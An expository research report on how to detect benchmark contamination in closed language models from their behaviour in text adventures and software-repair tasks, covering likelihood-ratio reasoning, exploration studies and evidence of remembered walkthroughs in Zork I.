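# Detecting benchmark contamination in closed language models from their behaviour in interactive tasks

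## What contamination is, and why it is hard to check in a closed model

Researchers and companies compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A score is evidence of ability only if the model did not learn the tasks or their answers beforehand. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it copied from the public web, where most benchmarks are also available. Contamination is the presence of a test's tasks, solutions or close equivalents in a model's training data. It is hardest to check in closed models, which a company offers only through its own service while withholding the training data and the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). People outside the company can test such a model, but they cannot look up whether its training data already contained the test.

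In an interactive task, the model acts, sees the result and acts again, over many steps. Examples include playing a text adventure, where the player types short commands and a program describes what happened, and fixing a bug in a software project. A model that learned about such a task in training may go straight to the right room or line of code without searching for it. Its behaviour may therefore provide evidence of contamination when the training data can't be inspected.

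### Contamination, exposure and inflation

Contamination is a statement about a data set. Exposure is the matching statement about a model: the company trained it on such material, whether or not its score changed. Inflation is the part of a score that the model would not have earned without exposure:

inflation = S(exposed) − S(unexposed)

Both terms refer to the same model, trained in the same way except for the leaked material. Outsiders can measure the first term for a closed model but not the second, because they cannot retrain the model without that material.

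Suppose a small game awards all of its 10 points for opening a safe. Within the game, the combination, 4172, appears only on a slip of paper in the attic. Two copies of one model play the game, and only copy A's training data included a walkthrough (a published list of actions that completes a game). If both copies climb to the attic, read the slip and open the safe, both score 10. Contamination and exposure are present, but inflation is zero. If A dials 4172 on its first move while B goes to the attic first, both still score 10 and inflation is still zero, although A's first move is hard to explain without exposure. If the game is then limited to five moves, too few to fetch the combination from the attic, A scores 10 and B scores 0, so inflation is 10 points.

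A model can know some of a benchmark's content without performing better for it. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark built on graphical adventure games, tested what GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet knew without playing by asking them about particular situations in the games. GPT-4o showed contamination and hallucination on 3 of 10 questions. In one case it revealed game-specific content but then failed to carry out the corresponding action in play, so that knowledge brought no gain. GPT-4o also played worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had shown no signs of contamination. This comparison between different models can't establish that contamination didn't inflate GPT-4o's score, since GPT-4o might have done even worse without what it knew.

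Repeated exposure to test items does not guarantee higher scores either. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models from scratch on data that included the test items up to 20 times. On three of the four data sets, scores rose at first but began to fall at around 10 repetitions. At 20, some were lower than those of a model trained without the test items. These models have only 124 million parameters, and the pattern may well be different for current, much larger models.

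### What can leak

Leaked task text usually helps a model least when nothing else leaks with it. Jiang and colleagues distinguish this case from what they call ground-truth contamination, in which the prompts and answers leak too. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the clean model scored 9.07, the model that had seen the passages scored 9.78, and the model that had also seen the answers scored 11.45. The opening text of a game or a typical bug report probably reveals even less than a reading passage, since the opening text doesn't include the later moves and the bug report doesn't include the fix.

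A full solution is the walkthrough for a game or, in software repair, the gold patch, which is the original human-written code change that the benchmark uses as its reference solution. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a suite of text-adventure benchmarks, gives an idea of how much a solution helps on Jericho, a collection of 54 games that people wrote for other people to play. The walkthroughs average 87 steps, and following them for 100 steps earns 58.2% of the available score.

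A game's source code is less convenient to use than a walkthrough but contains more information, because it defines every room, every object and the condition that solves each puzzle. In November 2025, Microsoft put the code of Zork I, II and III, among the best-known text adventures, under an open licence (Microsoft, 2025). It added the licence to existing repositories, so a web crawler could have copied the code before the announcement.

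Contamination also includes paraphrases and near-equivalents of test items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training item a semantic duplicate when learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. In one of their examples, the test problem asks for a function to flatten a nested list, and the training data contains a function that does the same job with different variable names and a different method. They searched about 260 gigabytes of the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data, and found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the problems in the CodeForces programming test. They also found that training on such duplicates can raise scores.

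Finally, a company may train the model on the test environment itself, by reinforcement learning. The model attempts the task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The model can learn a solution this way even if no document contains it. Text games suit this kind of training, and Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Fiction Games*, built Jericho for reinforcement learning, with the game's points as the reward. Test items can also end up in reinforcement-learning data by mistake. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, word for word in the data for that stage of Olmo 3's training. The Olmo team, which reports scores on ZebraLogic, has since fixed the error.

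### How it gets into the training data

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names web scraping as the most common route to contamination. Developers also take in test items when they reuse public training sets that contain them. Lambert lists popular sets that overlap with popular tests, including NuminaMath with the MATH benchmark and Evol-CodeAlpaca with the programming test HumanEval.

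Keeping a benchmark private blocks less than one might expect. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that it closes only the direct route. The material from which the authors wrote the tasks may be public, as it is for a private medical benchmark built on published case reports. Or the answer becomes public later: a benchmark freezes a software project as it stood before a repair, the project publishes the repair, and a model with a later training cutoff has read it. (A model with web access can also look up a solution in the middle of a test, with no training involved.)

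Researchers have themselves given test items to the companies. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed papers that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between late November 2022 and early October 2023. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to train on what people typed into the ChatGPT website, but not on what they sent through the API. Of the 212 relevant papers, 90 had used the website, together submitting about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks, sometimes with the correct labels. OpenAI could have trained on these samples, but the review could not determine whether it did.

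They also explain why a company would struggle to filter out such material even if it wanted to. The test items arrive surrounded by instructions and are sometimes cut short or deliberately altered, so they no longer match the published version. An interactive task could reveal more than a question does, because each run sends the game's text to the company move by move, and a successful run amounts to a walkthrough. A held-out task, one written or withheld so that the model cannot have trained on it, may stop being held out after its first use on a service that trains on its users' data.

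### What an outsider cannot see

Companies describe their training data in a phrase or two. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, quote Google's description of Gemini's data: "data from web documents, books, and code". Without the data itself, outsiders can't run the most direct check, a text-overlap search, which looks for runs of words that the test and the training data share.

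Even that person's search misses a good deal, because it relies on mechanical definitions of contamination. Google's PaLM team, for instance, counted a test item as contaminated if at least 70% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the training data. Such a rule misses paraphrases. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs.

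A likelihood test doesn't need the training data. Ordinary training raises the probability that a model assigns to the text it learns from, so the auditor computes the average of log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎), the log-probability of each token (a word or word fragment) given the tokens before it, and treats an unusually high value as a sign of exposure. However, some text scores high because it is easy to predict, whether or not the model was trained on it. Closed services also expose few or no log-probabilities. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) shows that the simplest versions of the test are weak even where log-probabilities are available. On 11 open models with known training data, the plain likelihood test separated seen from unseen data sets with an AUC of 0.585, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

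Contamination is even harder to detect when it comes from reinforcement learning. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* that this training erases the signal likelihood tests depend on, because it rewards results and does not push the model towards any particular text. They planted test problems in the reinforcement-learning data of open models and found that existing detectors performed close to random guessing. Their own detector does better, but it measures the model's uncertainty at every token, so it also requires token probabilities. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, look for traces of contamination in the model's internal layers, which requires access to the weights.

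Lau and colleagues tried to detect contamination from a model's outputs alone. At selected points in a document, they ask the model for the next token twice, once with the document alone and once with related documents placed before it. The extra context tends to improve predictions on unfamiliar text and disrupt them on text the model has memorised. The method worked very well on the 11 open models, with an AUC of 0.952, but did not work well on five commercial services. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied as an assistant 93% of the time instead of continuing the text, and produced the right token at about 1% of positions. Scores from Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models did not clearly separate old data sets from new ones. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that has been widely available online for years, scored no higher than the 2026 control texts on any of the five services.

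Lau and colleagues' explanation is that strong models predict familiar kinds of text so well that extra context changes few of their predictions. The method also needs prefill, a feature that lets the user write the start of the model's reply, and some providers have withdrawn it for newer models. Asking the model to recite the test is not a reliable substitute, because a failure to recite is weak evidence that the model never saw the text. Ravichander and colleagues report that by May 2024 GPT-4 no longer reproduced New York Times articles that it had earlier given almost word for word, probably because of further training or output filters.

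The obvious place to look for a remark about a remembered solution is a model's raw reasoning, the working it writes before it answers, but Cui and colleagues note that most closed reasoning models do not expose it. Outside testers can therefore say very little about contamination. The methods section of *Playing With AI* (2026), a test of commercial chatbots on Zork I, acknowledges that walkthroughs may be in the training data. It also states that general-purpose models have had no specific training on Zork, a claim that nobody outside the companies can verify.

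### The loop of observation and action

Outsiders can still observe a closed model's behaviour, and an interactive task produces a lot of it. Hausknecht and colleagues describe a text adventure as a partially observable decision process. The game's state s includes where the player is, where each object is and which doors are locked. The player sees only an observation o, a few lines of text that reveal part of s. When the player takes an action a, the game moves to a new state s′ by a rule T(s′ | s, a) and awards points by a rule R(s, a). The player has to work out both rules from the game's replies. Software repair can be described in the same way. The state is the whole repository, opening a file yields an observation, and editing the code is an action. The harness, which is the software and prompts that connect a model to a test, carries messages between them.

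A trajectory is the full record of one run, including observations, actions and any visible reasoning. A hidden fact is something the model needs to know to succeed but that is not in the prompt and that the model has not yet observed, such as the combination of the safe. Exploration means taking actions to learn about the environment rather than to score immediately. The uninformed baseline is the best result a player can achieve if they must discover every hidden fact during the run.

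A question with one answer has almost none of this structure. Angulo and colleagues imagine two students who both score 92% in an exam, one by reasoning and one with the answer key. A reader can't tell them apart from their scores. In a trajectory, every action follows a known set of observations, so a reader can check what the player could have known at each step. Luck is also less likely to explain success than in a multiple-choice exam. Hausknecht and colleagues estimate that a vocabulary of 700 words allows about 240 billion four-word commands, of which perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment.

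### General knowledge and knowledge of this test

Players use general knowledge to choose commands rather than drawing them at random. Hausknecht and colleagues point out that a person who meets a locked chest knows at once that it needs a key and probably contains something useful. Anyone who has played old text adventures also knows that cellars are dark, that darkness is deadly and that one should find a lamp early. Knowing that the lamp in Zork I is in the living room of the white house, however, is knowledge of that specific game.

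In the cases in between, it is harder to tell where a model's knowledge came from. Zork also hides a trap door under a rug in that living room, and later games borrowed so much from Zork that looking under rugs may be a good strategy across the genre. A model could have learned it from a Zork walkthrough, from the imitations or from both. Measurements can be ambiguous in the same way. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) includes a check in which GPT-4.1-mini answered navigation questions about 11 Jericho games without seeing any gameplay. It got 10.9% right on Zork I and less than 20% on every game, which the paper interprets as minimal contamination. The paper adds that random guessing or "generic text adventure knowledge" would produce most of these results, but the percentages can't distinguish guessing from generic knowledge.

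General knowledge can also raise a model's score considerably. Cui and colleagues use the term domain information for what a player would otherwise have to discover by exploring, such as the forms of command that a game accepts. Adding a list of these forms to the prompt raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 18% to 32% on a set of simple cooking games. A model that had learned them in training would start with a similar advantage. Few people would call that cheating, but the benchmark is partly meant to test whether a model can discover them. Cui and colleagues also wanted to count the steps that a model wastes, but found no objective way to do it, because a step is wasted only if the model already knew enough to skip it, and prior knowledge "cannot be directly audited".

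Angulo and colleagues define contamination relative to the claim that a score is meant to support. In their account, prior access to a benchmark is harmless in itself, but becomes contamination when it lets the model reach the score by means other than the claimed capability. This report uses the term more broadly, to describe the data alone, but their criterion is the right one for judging whether a score is inflated. For example, knowing where the lamp is in Zork inflates a score meant to show that a model can find its way in an unknown place, but not one meant to show only that it can finish Zork.

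Software repair raises the same problem with more money at stake. A benchmark may be drawn from famous open-source projects, and a model may have learned from training how those projects arrange their files. Someone who wants a tool for maintaining those projects should count that familiarity as part of the model's ability, and treat only memory of the gold patch as inflation. A firm that uses the score to predict performance on its own private code will not benefit from that familiarity, so for that firm the points gained from it are inflation too.

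## What success without exploration can prove

In the example of the safe, skill alone can't explain why a player dials 4172 before visiting the attic. When the right action depends on a hidden fact, an uninformed player must either take steps to learn that fact or guess it. So a model that repeatedly skips those steps and still succeeds must already have had the fact.

Each step can fail in a real game. The action may not depend on the hidden fact, for example if a crowbar also opens the safe. The fact may be easy to guess, such as a combination of 1234. Or the model may have seen the fact in a line of the prompt that the auditor overlooked. Even when every step holds, we can conclude only that the model had information it didn't gather by playing. That information could have come from training or from a leak during the test, and it may not have raised the score.

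### Skill, luck and inside knowledge

Efficient play, with few wasted steps, is the pattern that auditors can most easily mistake for prior knowledge of the test, but a model can play efficiently without that knowledge. It may go to the attic early because people keep old papers there, then read the slip and open the safe within a handful of moves. A reasoning model can also think through steps instead of trying them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, counts only the moves a player submits, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves without adding to its count.

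Play that beats the uninformed baseline points to contamination. The baseline already assumes perfect skill, so better reasoning can't explain a higher score. Luck can explain one in a single game, but it averages out over many separate games, so a model that stays above the baseline had extra information.

It is easier to recognise when a model acts on a fact it never observed. If it dials the correct code, 4172, on its first move, that one action may be enough, because a blind guess succeeds once in 10,000 tries. The ARC Prize Foundation reports a real case in *ARC-AGI-3*, from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think on its older grid puzzles. The model received the puzzles as grids of integers, and the prompt did not mention the benchmark's name or the colours the integers represent. In its reasoning, the model still correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. This is good evidence that Gemini's training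 included puzzles in this format. It is much weaker evidence that the training included the private test puzzles, because the public examples use the same colours.

### A key in one of eight rooms

Suppose that a key lies in one of eight rooms, each equally likely, and that nothing outside a room shows what is inside. In any search order, the key is equally likely to be in the first room opened, the second, and so on to the eighth. The uninformed baseline for this puzzle is therefore an average of (1 + 2 + … + 8) / 8 = 4.5 rooms opened.

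A model now plays four independent puzzles of this kind and goes straight to the right room every time. If it is uninformed, it has done this by chance. If it learned the locations in training, assume that it recalls and uses them correctly 90% of the time. Then:

P(four hits | uninformed) = (1/8)⁴ = 1/4096

P(four hits | exposed) = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656

likelihood ratio ≈ 0.656 × 4096 ≈ 2,690

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed play is under exposure than under chance. To convert this into a probability of exposure, the auditor needs a prior, the probability they would have given before seeing the runs. A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives odds of about 299 to 1, or a probability of about 99.7%.

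Almost all of that strength comes from assuming a 1/8 chance of guessing right. Game writers don't hide keys at random, and a model that has learned the genre's conventions may guess well. If it guesses right half the time, the chance of four hits without exposure is 1/16, the ratio falls to about 10.5, and the same 10% prior rises to only about 54%. At that rate, it would take 14 straight hits to provide evidence as strong as four did at 1/8.

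Auditors should therefore put most of their effort into estimating the guess rate. In some environments, the design determines that rate. *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* (2025) describes a robot-control system for TEACh, a simulated household that scatters objects at random. The system does not use a language model's common sense to search for objects, because they may be in unlikely places, such as a potato in the garbage bin. An estimate of 1/8 is fair there, but too low for a game in which a person chose the hiding places.

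The guess rate also changes as the model sees more. *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) mostly measures where models predict objects will be before they have seen anything in a room. It notes that a robot in a real room would also use what it has seen, since a night stand usually stands beside a bed. An auditor also has to calculate the chance of a right guess given every observation up to that moment. For example, a trail of muddy footprints may have narrowed the possible rooms from eight to two.

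The 90% figure matters less, because four hits would still give a ratio of 256 and a probability of 96.6% if an exposed model used its knowledge only half the time. If the model had played a fifth puzzle and missed, the ratio would have dropped from 2,690 to about 307, so an auditor who reports the hits must also report the misses.

A striking run is also weaker evidence if it was found by searching through many runs. Cui and colleagues have released 47,022 trajectories from their text-adventure suite. If each one contained four of these eight-room puzzles, uninformed players would get all four right by luck in about 11 trajectories.

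Exploration doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated, because models often fail to use information they have. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions inside the environments of three agent benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, they saw documentation for a command that returns the full solution in more than 90% of runs and used it in fewer than 7%. These solutions were in the environment, not in the model's training data, so the comparison with contamination is loose. Still, a model that explores all eight rooms may well have had the walkthrough in its training data.

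### Why five runs of one game are not five observations

Benchmarks often repeat each game to get a stable score. Cui and colleagues run every game five times, with fixed random seeds and, where the service allows it, at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. Because the key is in the same room every time, these repeats add almost nothing to the likelihood argument.

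Suppose an uninformed model always tries the kitchen first, and the game's author happened to put the key there. The model then succeeds in all five runs, but only one coincidence has occurred, and its probability is 1/8. The correct likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 1/8 = 7.2, which raises a 10% prior to 44%. An auditor who treats the runs as independent will calculate 7.2⁵, or about 19,300, and report a probability above 99.9%.

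A higher temperature makes the runs differ, but they all still reflect the same preference for kitchens. The auditor should count separate hidden facts, though even those can be linked. If an author always hides the key under a flowerpot, four of that author's games are closer to one observation than to four.

### How language models usually explore

Researchers have repeatedly found that uninformed models explore poorly, so a lack of exploration is not a strong sign of contamination by itself.

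In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems. In a bandit problem, the player repeatedly chooses among buttons with unknown odds of giving a reward and sees only the result of the button it pressed. In the main version, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 played 20 runs of 500 rounds each, and in more than 60% of the runs it stopped pressing the best button after the early rounds. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a running summary of each button's average reward and an instruction to reason step by step.

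*LLMs Are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in Google's open Gemma 2 models. Given 10 buttons and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried 4 buttons on average and the two larger ones tried 6.5. The models did nearly all of this exploration in the first ten rounds.

A low score on such a task can come from poor exploration or from poor use of what the model found. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, separate the two. Let R* be the best possible return, R the return that the model earned, and P the return that a perfect planner could earn from what the model has seen so far. Then:

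R* − R = (R* − P) + (P − R)

The first bracket is the exploration gap, the loss due to information the model never observed, and the second is the exploitation gap, the loss due to not using the information it did observe.

The test was a grid of rooms with balls of different values placed at random. The model could collect three balls per episode. Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered 58% of the grid and GPT-4o 54%, both less than a random walk's 69%. Their exploration gaps were also larger, averaging about a third of the maximum return, compared with 13% for Mistral Large and 16% for o1-mini, which covered 79% and 88% of the grid. No model that covered less than 60% had an average gap below 32%.

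The same experiment shows why comparing a model with random play is a poor test for contamination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw less of the grid than the random walk but collected about four times as much reward. It couldn't have known where the balls were from training, since the researchers had placed them at random. It scored higher because it was better at going back to the good balls it had found.

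In January 2026, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, in *Failing to Explore* (2026), compared models with search scripts only a few lines long. They built three tasks, each with tempting but inferior solutions that are easy to find early, and ran every model at least 40 times per task:

- In HillSearch, the player looks for the highest point of a hidden curve that has seven low hills and one tall, narrow peak.
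- In TreeSearch, it moves through a tree where some branches start well and then level off, while others start badly and end high.
- In MaxSatSearch, it sets 15 true-or-false variables to satisfy 120 hidden conditions, 80 of which are copies of a single condition.

With 48 queries, GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting earned 72%, 63% and 78% of the maximum reward on the three tasks. The scripts earned 97%, 96% and 84%. Splitting GPT-5's 48 queries into four separate runs and keeping the best result raised its TreeSearch reward from 63% to 94%. A single long run could have made the same queries, so GPT-5 was probably losing reward by sticking with an early choice.

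Newer models still have the problem. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 four-letter strings. One set of values came from a formula and two from real protein experiments, with the amino-acid names scrambled so that no model could answer from memory. On the formula-based set, Claude Opus 4.7 spent 75% of its measurements on strings it had already measured, and all five models ended with a worse pick than a simple script. On one protein set, GPT-6.1 Sol finished slightly ahead of the script, though the lead is uncertain.

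A model can also stop exploring because it has drawn a wrong conclusion. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) records a run in which Claude Opus 5 failed once to fuse two gems, wrote "never combine tier-3 gems", and then repeated an incomplete plan. Someone who saw only the model's actions could mistake this confidence for knowledge.

One likely cause is that developers tune agents to finish tasks in few interactions, as *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) argues. Instructions also matter. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) removed the task and told models to explore freely for up to 100 steps. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of the places, objects and possible actions on a prepared checklist, while GPT-4.1 found 49.3%.

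Little exploration is common and usually lowers reward, so the sign to look for is little exploration together with high reward. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a model revealed four of eight hidden values, started committing to actions and scored 0, while a version with further training revealed all eight and scored 1. If a model regularly scored 1 after revealing only four values, that would need an explanation.

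Even then, the explanation may be practice on similar tasks. Ye and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on tasks from three text environments. Its average success rate rose from 23.4% to 73.9%, while its coverage during free exploration fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. The training rewarded success and gave the model no reason to explore. When the researchers moved objects in one of the environments and changed the rules for using them, models trained this way did much worse. A company that trains a model on environments resembling a benchmark could produce the same combination of low exploration and high reward without training on any test item.

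### Measuring it in a trajectory

To apply the argument to a real game, an auditor first needs to estimate the uninformed baseline. This takes one line of arithmetic for the eight rooms, but most games are too complicated for that. *ARC-AGI-3* instead uses results from ten members of the public playing each game for the first time. The reference for each level is roughly the median number of moves among those who complete it. Ordinary players don't play perfectly, so a model that uses fewer moves than the reference hasn't necessarily beaten the uninformed baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* also excludes levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries, which limits what a model can achieve by luck.

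The scoring rule caps the credit for beating the human reference at a ratio of 1.15, so that a two-move exploit on a level that takes people 20 moves can't dominate the average. The cap is sensible for scoring, but it hides the most interesting cases for detecting contamination, so an auditor should keep the uncapped ratio.

Scripted players cost less than people, and they can show how much knowing a hidden fact improves results. Karim and Keon ran two nearly identical scripts, one that had to guess which candidates worked at all and one that they told in advance. The informed script's final pick was clearly better on one protein set (2.63 against 2.05) but no better on the other (6.02 against 6.09). A model that had learned the same fact in training might therefore not stand out on the second set. The best tasks for detecting such knowledge are ones where the informed and uninformed scripts'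 final results differ widely.

With a baseline in hand, the auditor can calculate several quantities from each trajectory:

- **Coverage** is the share of the relevant places, objects or facts that the model examined. *Clearing the Fog* (2026) separates things that merely appeared on the screen from things the model inspected. In a simulated online shop, a product in the search results counts as exposed, and it counts as focused only once the model has opened its page.
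- **The step ratio** is the baseline number of steps divided by the number the model took. Values that stay above 1 over many separate games point to prior information.
- **Use before discovery** compares two moments for each hidden fact: the step at which it first appears in an observation, and the first step at which the model takes an action that depends on it. If the action comes first, the model guessed or already knew.
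- **The evidence total** combines the hidden facts. If g is the chance of guessing a fact and p the chance that an exposed model would use it, a correct first attempt adds log(p/g) and a wrong one adds log((1 − p)/(1 − g)). Each separate fact counts once, however many times the model replays the game.

Use before discovery is the most informative of these for a single run. It also avoids the difficulty Cui and colleagues met when they tried to count wasted steps, because the auditor needs to know only what the game had shown, not what the model knew. Existing tools can already perform part of this check. Engländer and colleagues detect discovery and use separately, and identify use by searching the agent's commands for the name of the planted solution. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of web agents, checks whether the last item an agent inspected before committing was the right one.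 An agent that bought the right product without opening any product page would fail this check but still complete the task, and an auditor wants to find such runs.

It is harder to decide which facts are hidden and which actions depend on them. In a software repair, for example, the location of the bug isn't hidden if the bug report names the file. Someone has to make these decisions for each environment, ideally before seeing the trajectories.

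The eight-room puzzle shows why coverage and reward have to be considered together. The figures below are averages for four kinds of player. Three search the remaining rooms at random if their first choice is wrong, and the fourth gives up after two rooms.

| Player | Rooms opened per puzzle | Coverage | Keys found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed, keeps searching | 4.5 | 56% | 100% |
| Uninformed, gives up after two rooms | 1.9 | 23% | 25% |
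| Guesses right half the time from genre habits | 3.0 | 38% | 100% |
| Exposed, right first time in 90% of puzzles | 1.4 | 18% | 100% |

The player who gives up has about the same coverage as the player exposed to the test, but the two differ in how many keys they find. The player with genre habits is a bigger problem because it beats the baseline of 4.5 rooms without any exposure. That baseline assumes that every room is equally likely to hold a key. When a person chooses the hiding places, a fair baseline has to account for what a newcomer who knows the genre would guess, which lowers it here to 3.0 rooms.

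The model's own behaviour in other games can help set that baseline. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) recorded what five models did at each step of a grid-based task. The strongest models scanned and measured their surroundings mainly in the first few steps, then mostly moved. If a model also starts unfamiliar text adventures by looking around, but starts one famous game by walking straight to the treasure, a general tendency to explore too little can't explain the difference.

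## Evidence from recorded play

TALES, a suite of text adventures by Cui and colleagues, is a good place to look for this pattern because it includes Zork I and many other games with published walkthroughs. The latest version of the paper, from December 2026, adds long runs by two of the strongest models. Some of these runs contain clear signs of remembered solutions, but it is much harder to tell how many points the models gained from remembering them.

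### How TALES works and what the models scored

TALES has 122 tasks. Of these, 68 are synthetic games that researchers built to test computer programs. In them, the player cooks from a recipe, does household chores or carries out simple science experiments such as melting lead. The other 54 are the human-written Jericho games.

The prompt gives the model no list of accepted commands, no map and no hints. Each run in the main test lasts at most 100 steps, and its result is the highest score the model reached, as a percentage of the game's maximum. Cui and colleagues tested 76 configurations (models with particular settings) this way and normally ran each task five times. They then had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 play the Jericho games for 500 steps at maximum reasoning effort, with no way to save a position or undo a move.

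Average score on the 54 Jericho games, in percent:

| Player | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.2 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 (one run per game) | 22.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.0 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.9 | 66.9 |
| Walkthrough | 58.2 | 95.8 |

Astra was clearly not replaying a perfect walkthrough of every game. It scored 29 to 33 points below the walkthrough at every budget from 100 to 500 steps. In 29 of the 54 games, none of Astra's runs reached the maximum score, although the walkthrough reaches it within 500 steps in 21 of those 29. The walkthrough's score at each budget is a useful reference but not an upper limit, because a player could collect more of the points early.

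The results for single games vary enormously. These are scores after 500 steps, in percent:

| Game | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Walkthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zork I | 85.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Zork III | 100.0 | 91.4 | 100.0 |
| Lost Pig | 100.0 | 91.4 | 85.7 |
| Infidel | 59.8 | 6.0 | 100.0 |
| The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy | 39.5 | 27.5 | 100.0 |
| Spellbreaker | 11.7 | 11.7 | 100.0 |

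Infocom published both Spellbreaker and Zork, and anyone who downloads Jericho gets the walkthroughs for both. Yet on Spellbreaker, both models ended with the score that the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached in 100 steps. On Lost Pig, both models beat Jericho's walkthrough, so they must have learned about the points it misses somewhere else or found them in play. On Infidel, two models of similar overall strength scored more than 50 points apart. An auditor should therefore judge exposure game by game and not assume that a model remembers a game because its solution is online.

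### Near-perfect scores on the synthetic games

The best models score close to the maximum on the synthetic games. Claude Fable 5 scored 100% on three of the four collections and 93.3% on the fourth, which contains the science experiments. These scores provide little evidence for or against contamination. A player following the walkthroughs also scores 100% within 100 steps, and the tasks are short enough that a competent player can search every room and still finish in time. Informed and uninformed players may therefore get the same score, as in the safe example, where both copies of the model scored 10 when they had enough moves.

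Models could have seen the TALES games in training, because TALES draws its synthetic games from published test sets and uses the same games by default in every run. The number of steps a model needs and a comparison with fresh games would both be more informative than its score. Changing one setting in TALES produces different games for ALFWorld, the collection of household chores. If a model did as well on those as on the default games, memory of the default games could not explain its score.

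Scores on the synthetic games show that the best models can learn which commands a game accepts, search a building and carry out a short plan. Their failures on Jericho therefore need another explanation, such as longer games and less predictable puzzles. A rise in Jericho scores may also come partly from improvement in these general skills, since scores on the synthetic games have risen over the same period.

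### Signs of recall in Zork I

On the first step of Zork I, when GPT-6 Astra had seen only the opening of the game, its reasoning summary included the words "I know the classic walkthrough". The remark is direct evidence of exposure, but a model can be wrong about its own memory. Tsai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?*, asked ChatGPT for a walkthrough of the same game. It readily agreed but invented one in which the player finds a brass lantern in the mailbox.

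The scores make Astra's remark much more believable, and Claude Opus 5.5's results are even stronger evidence. It averaged 100%, so all five runs collected every point in Zork I within 500 steps. The walkthrough takes 300 to 400 steps, which would leave a newcomer only 100 to 200 extra moves to find the treasures, solve the puzzles and survive the maze. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) note in *TextQuests*, a benchmark of 25 Infocom games, that such games can take people more than 30 hours.

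An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, was ahead of the walkthrough for a while. It averaged 32.2% of the points in its first 100 steps of Zork I (about 113 out of 350), compared with 29.1% for the walkthrough. None of these studies measured an uninformed baseline, so it isn't possible to calculate how surprising this is. Older systems scored far lower. Tsai and colleagues list about 10 points for a program with general rules for text games, and 33 to 39 for systems that had practised on Zork thousands of times. Those systems understood language much less well than Claude Opus 5, so knowledge of the game explains only part of the difference.

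The other sign that Cui and colleagues report is weaker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is one of the few closed models whose raw reasoning they could read. When its sword glowed blue in Zork I, it guessed at a danger from "Zork lore (like a grue)". A grue is a monster that eats players in the dark, and the game had not yet mentioned one. This matters because Zork prints the word as soon as a player enters a dark room, as a transcript from Tsai and colleagues shows. The remark would be no evidence if it came after that message. Even without the message, the remark shows only that the model's training data included something about Zork, which could have been an article on the history of games. The model then decided to explore the available paths, which it would hardly need to do if it had memorised the route.

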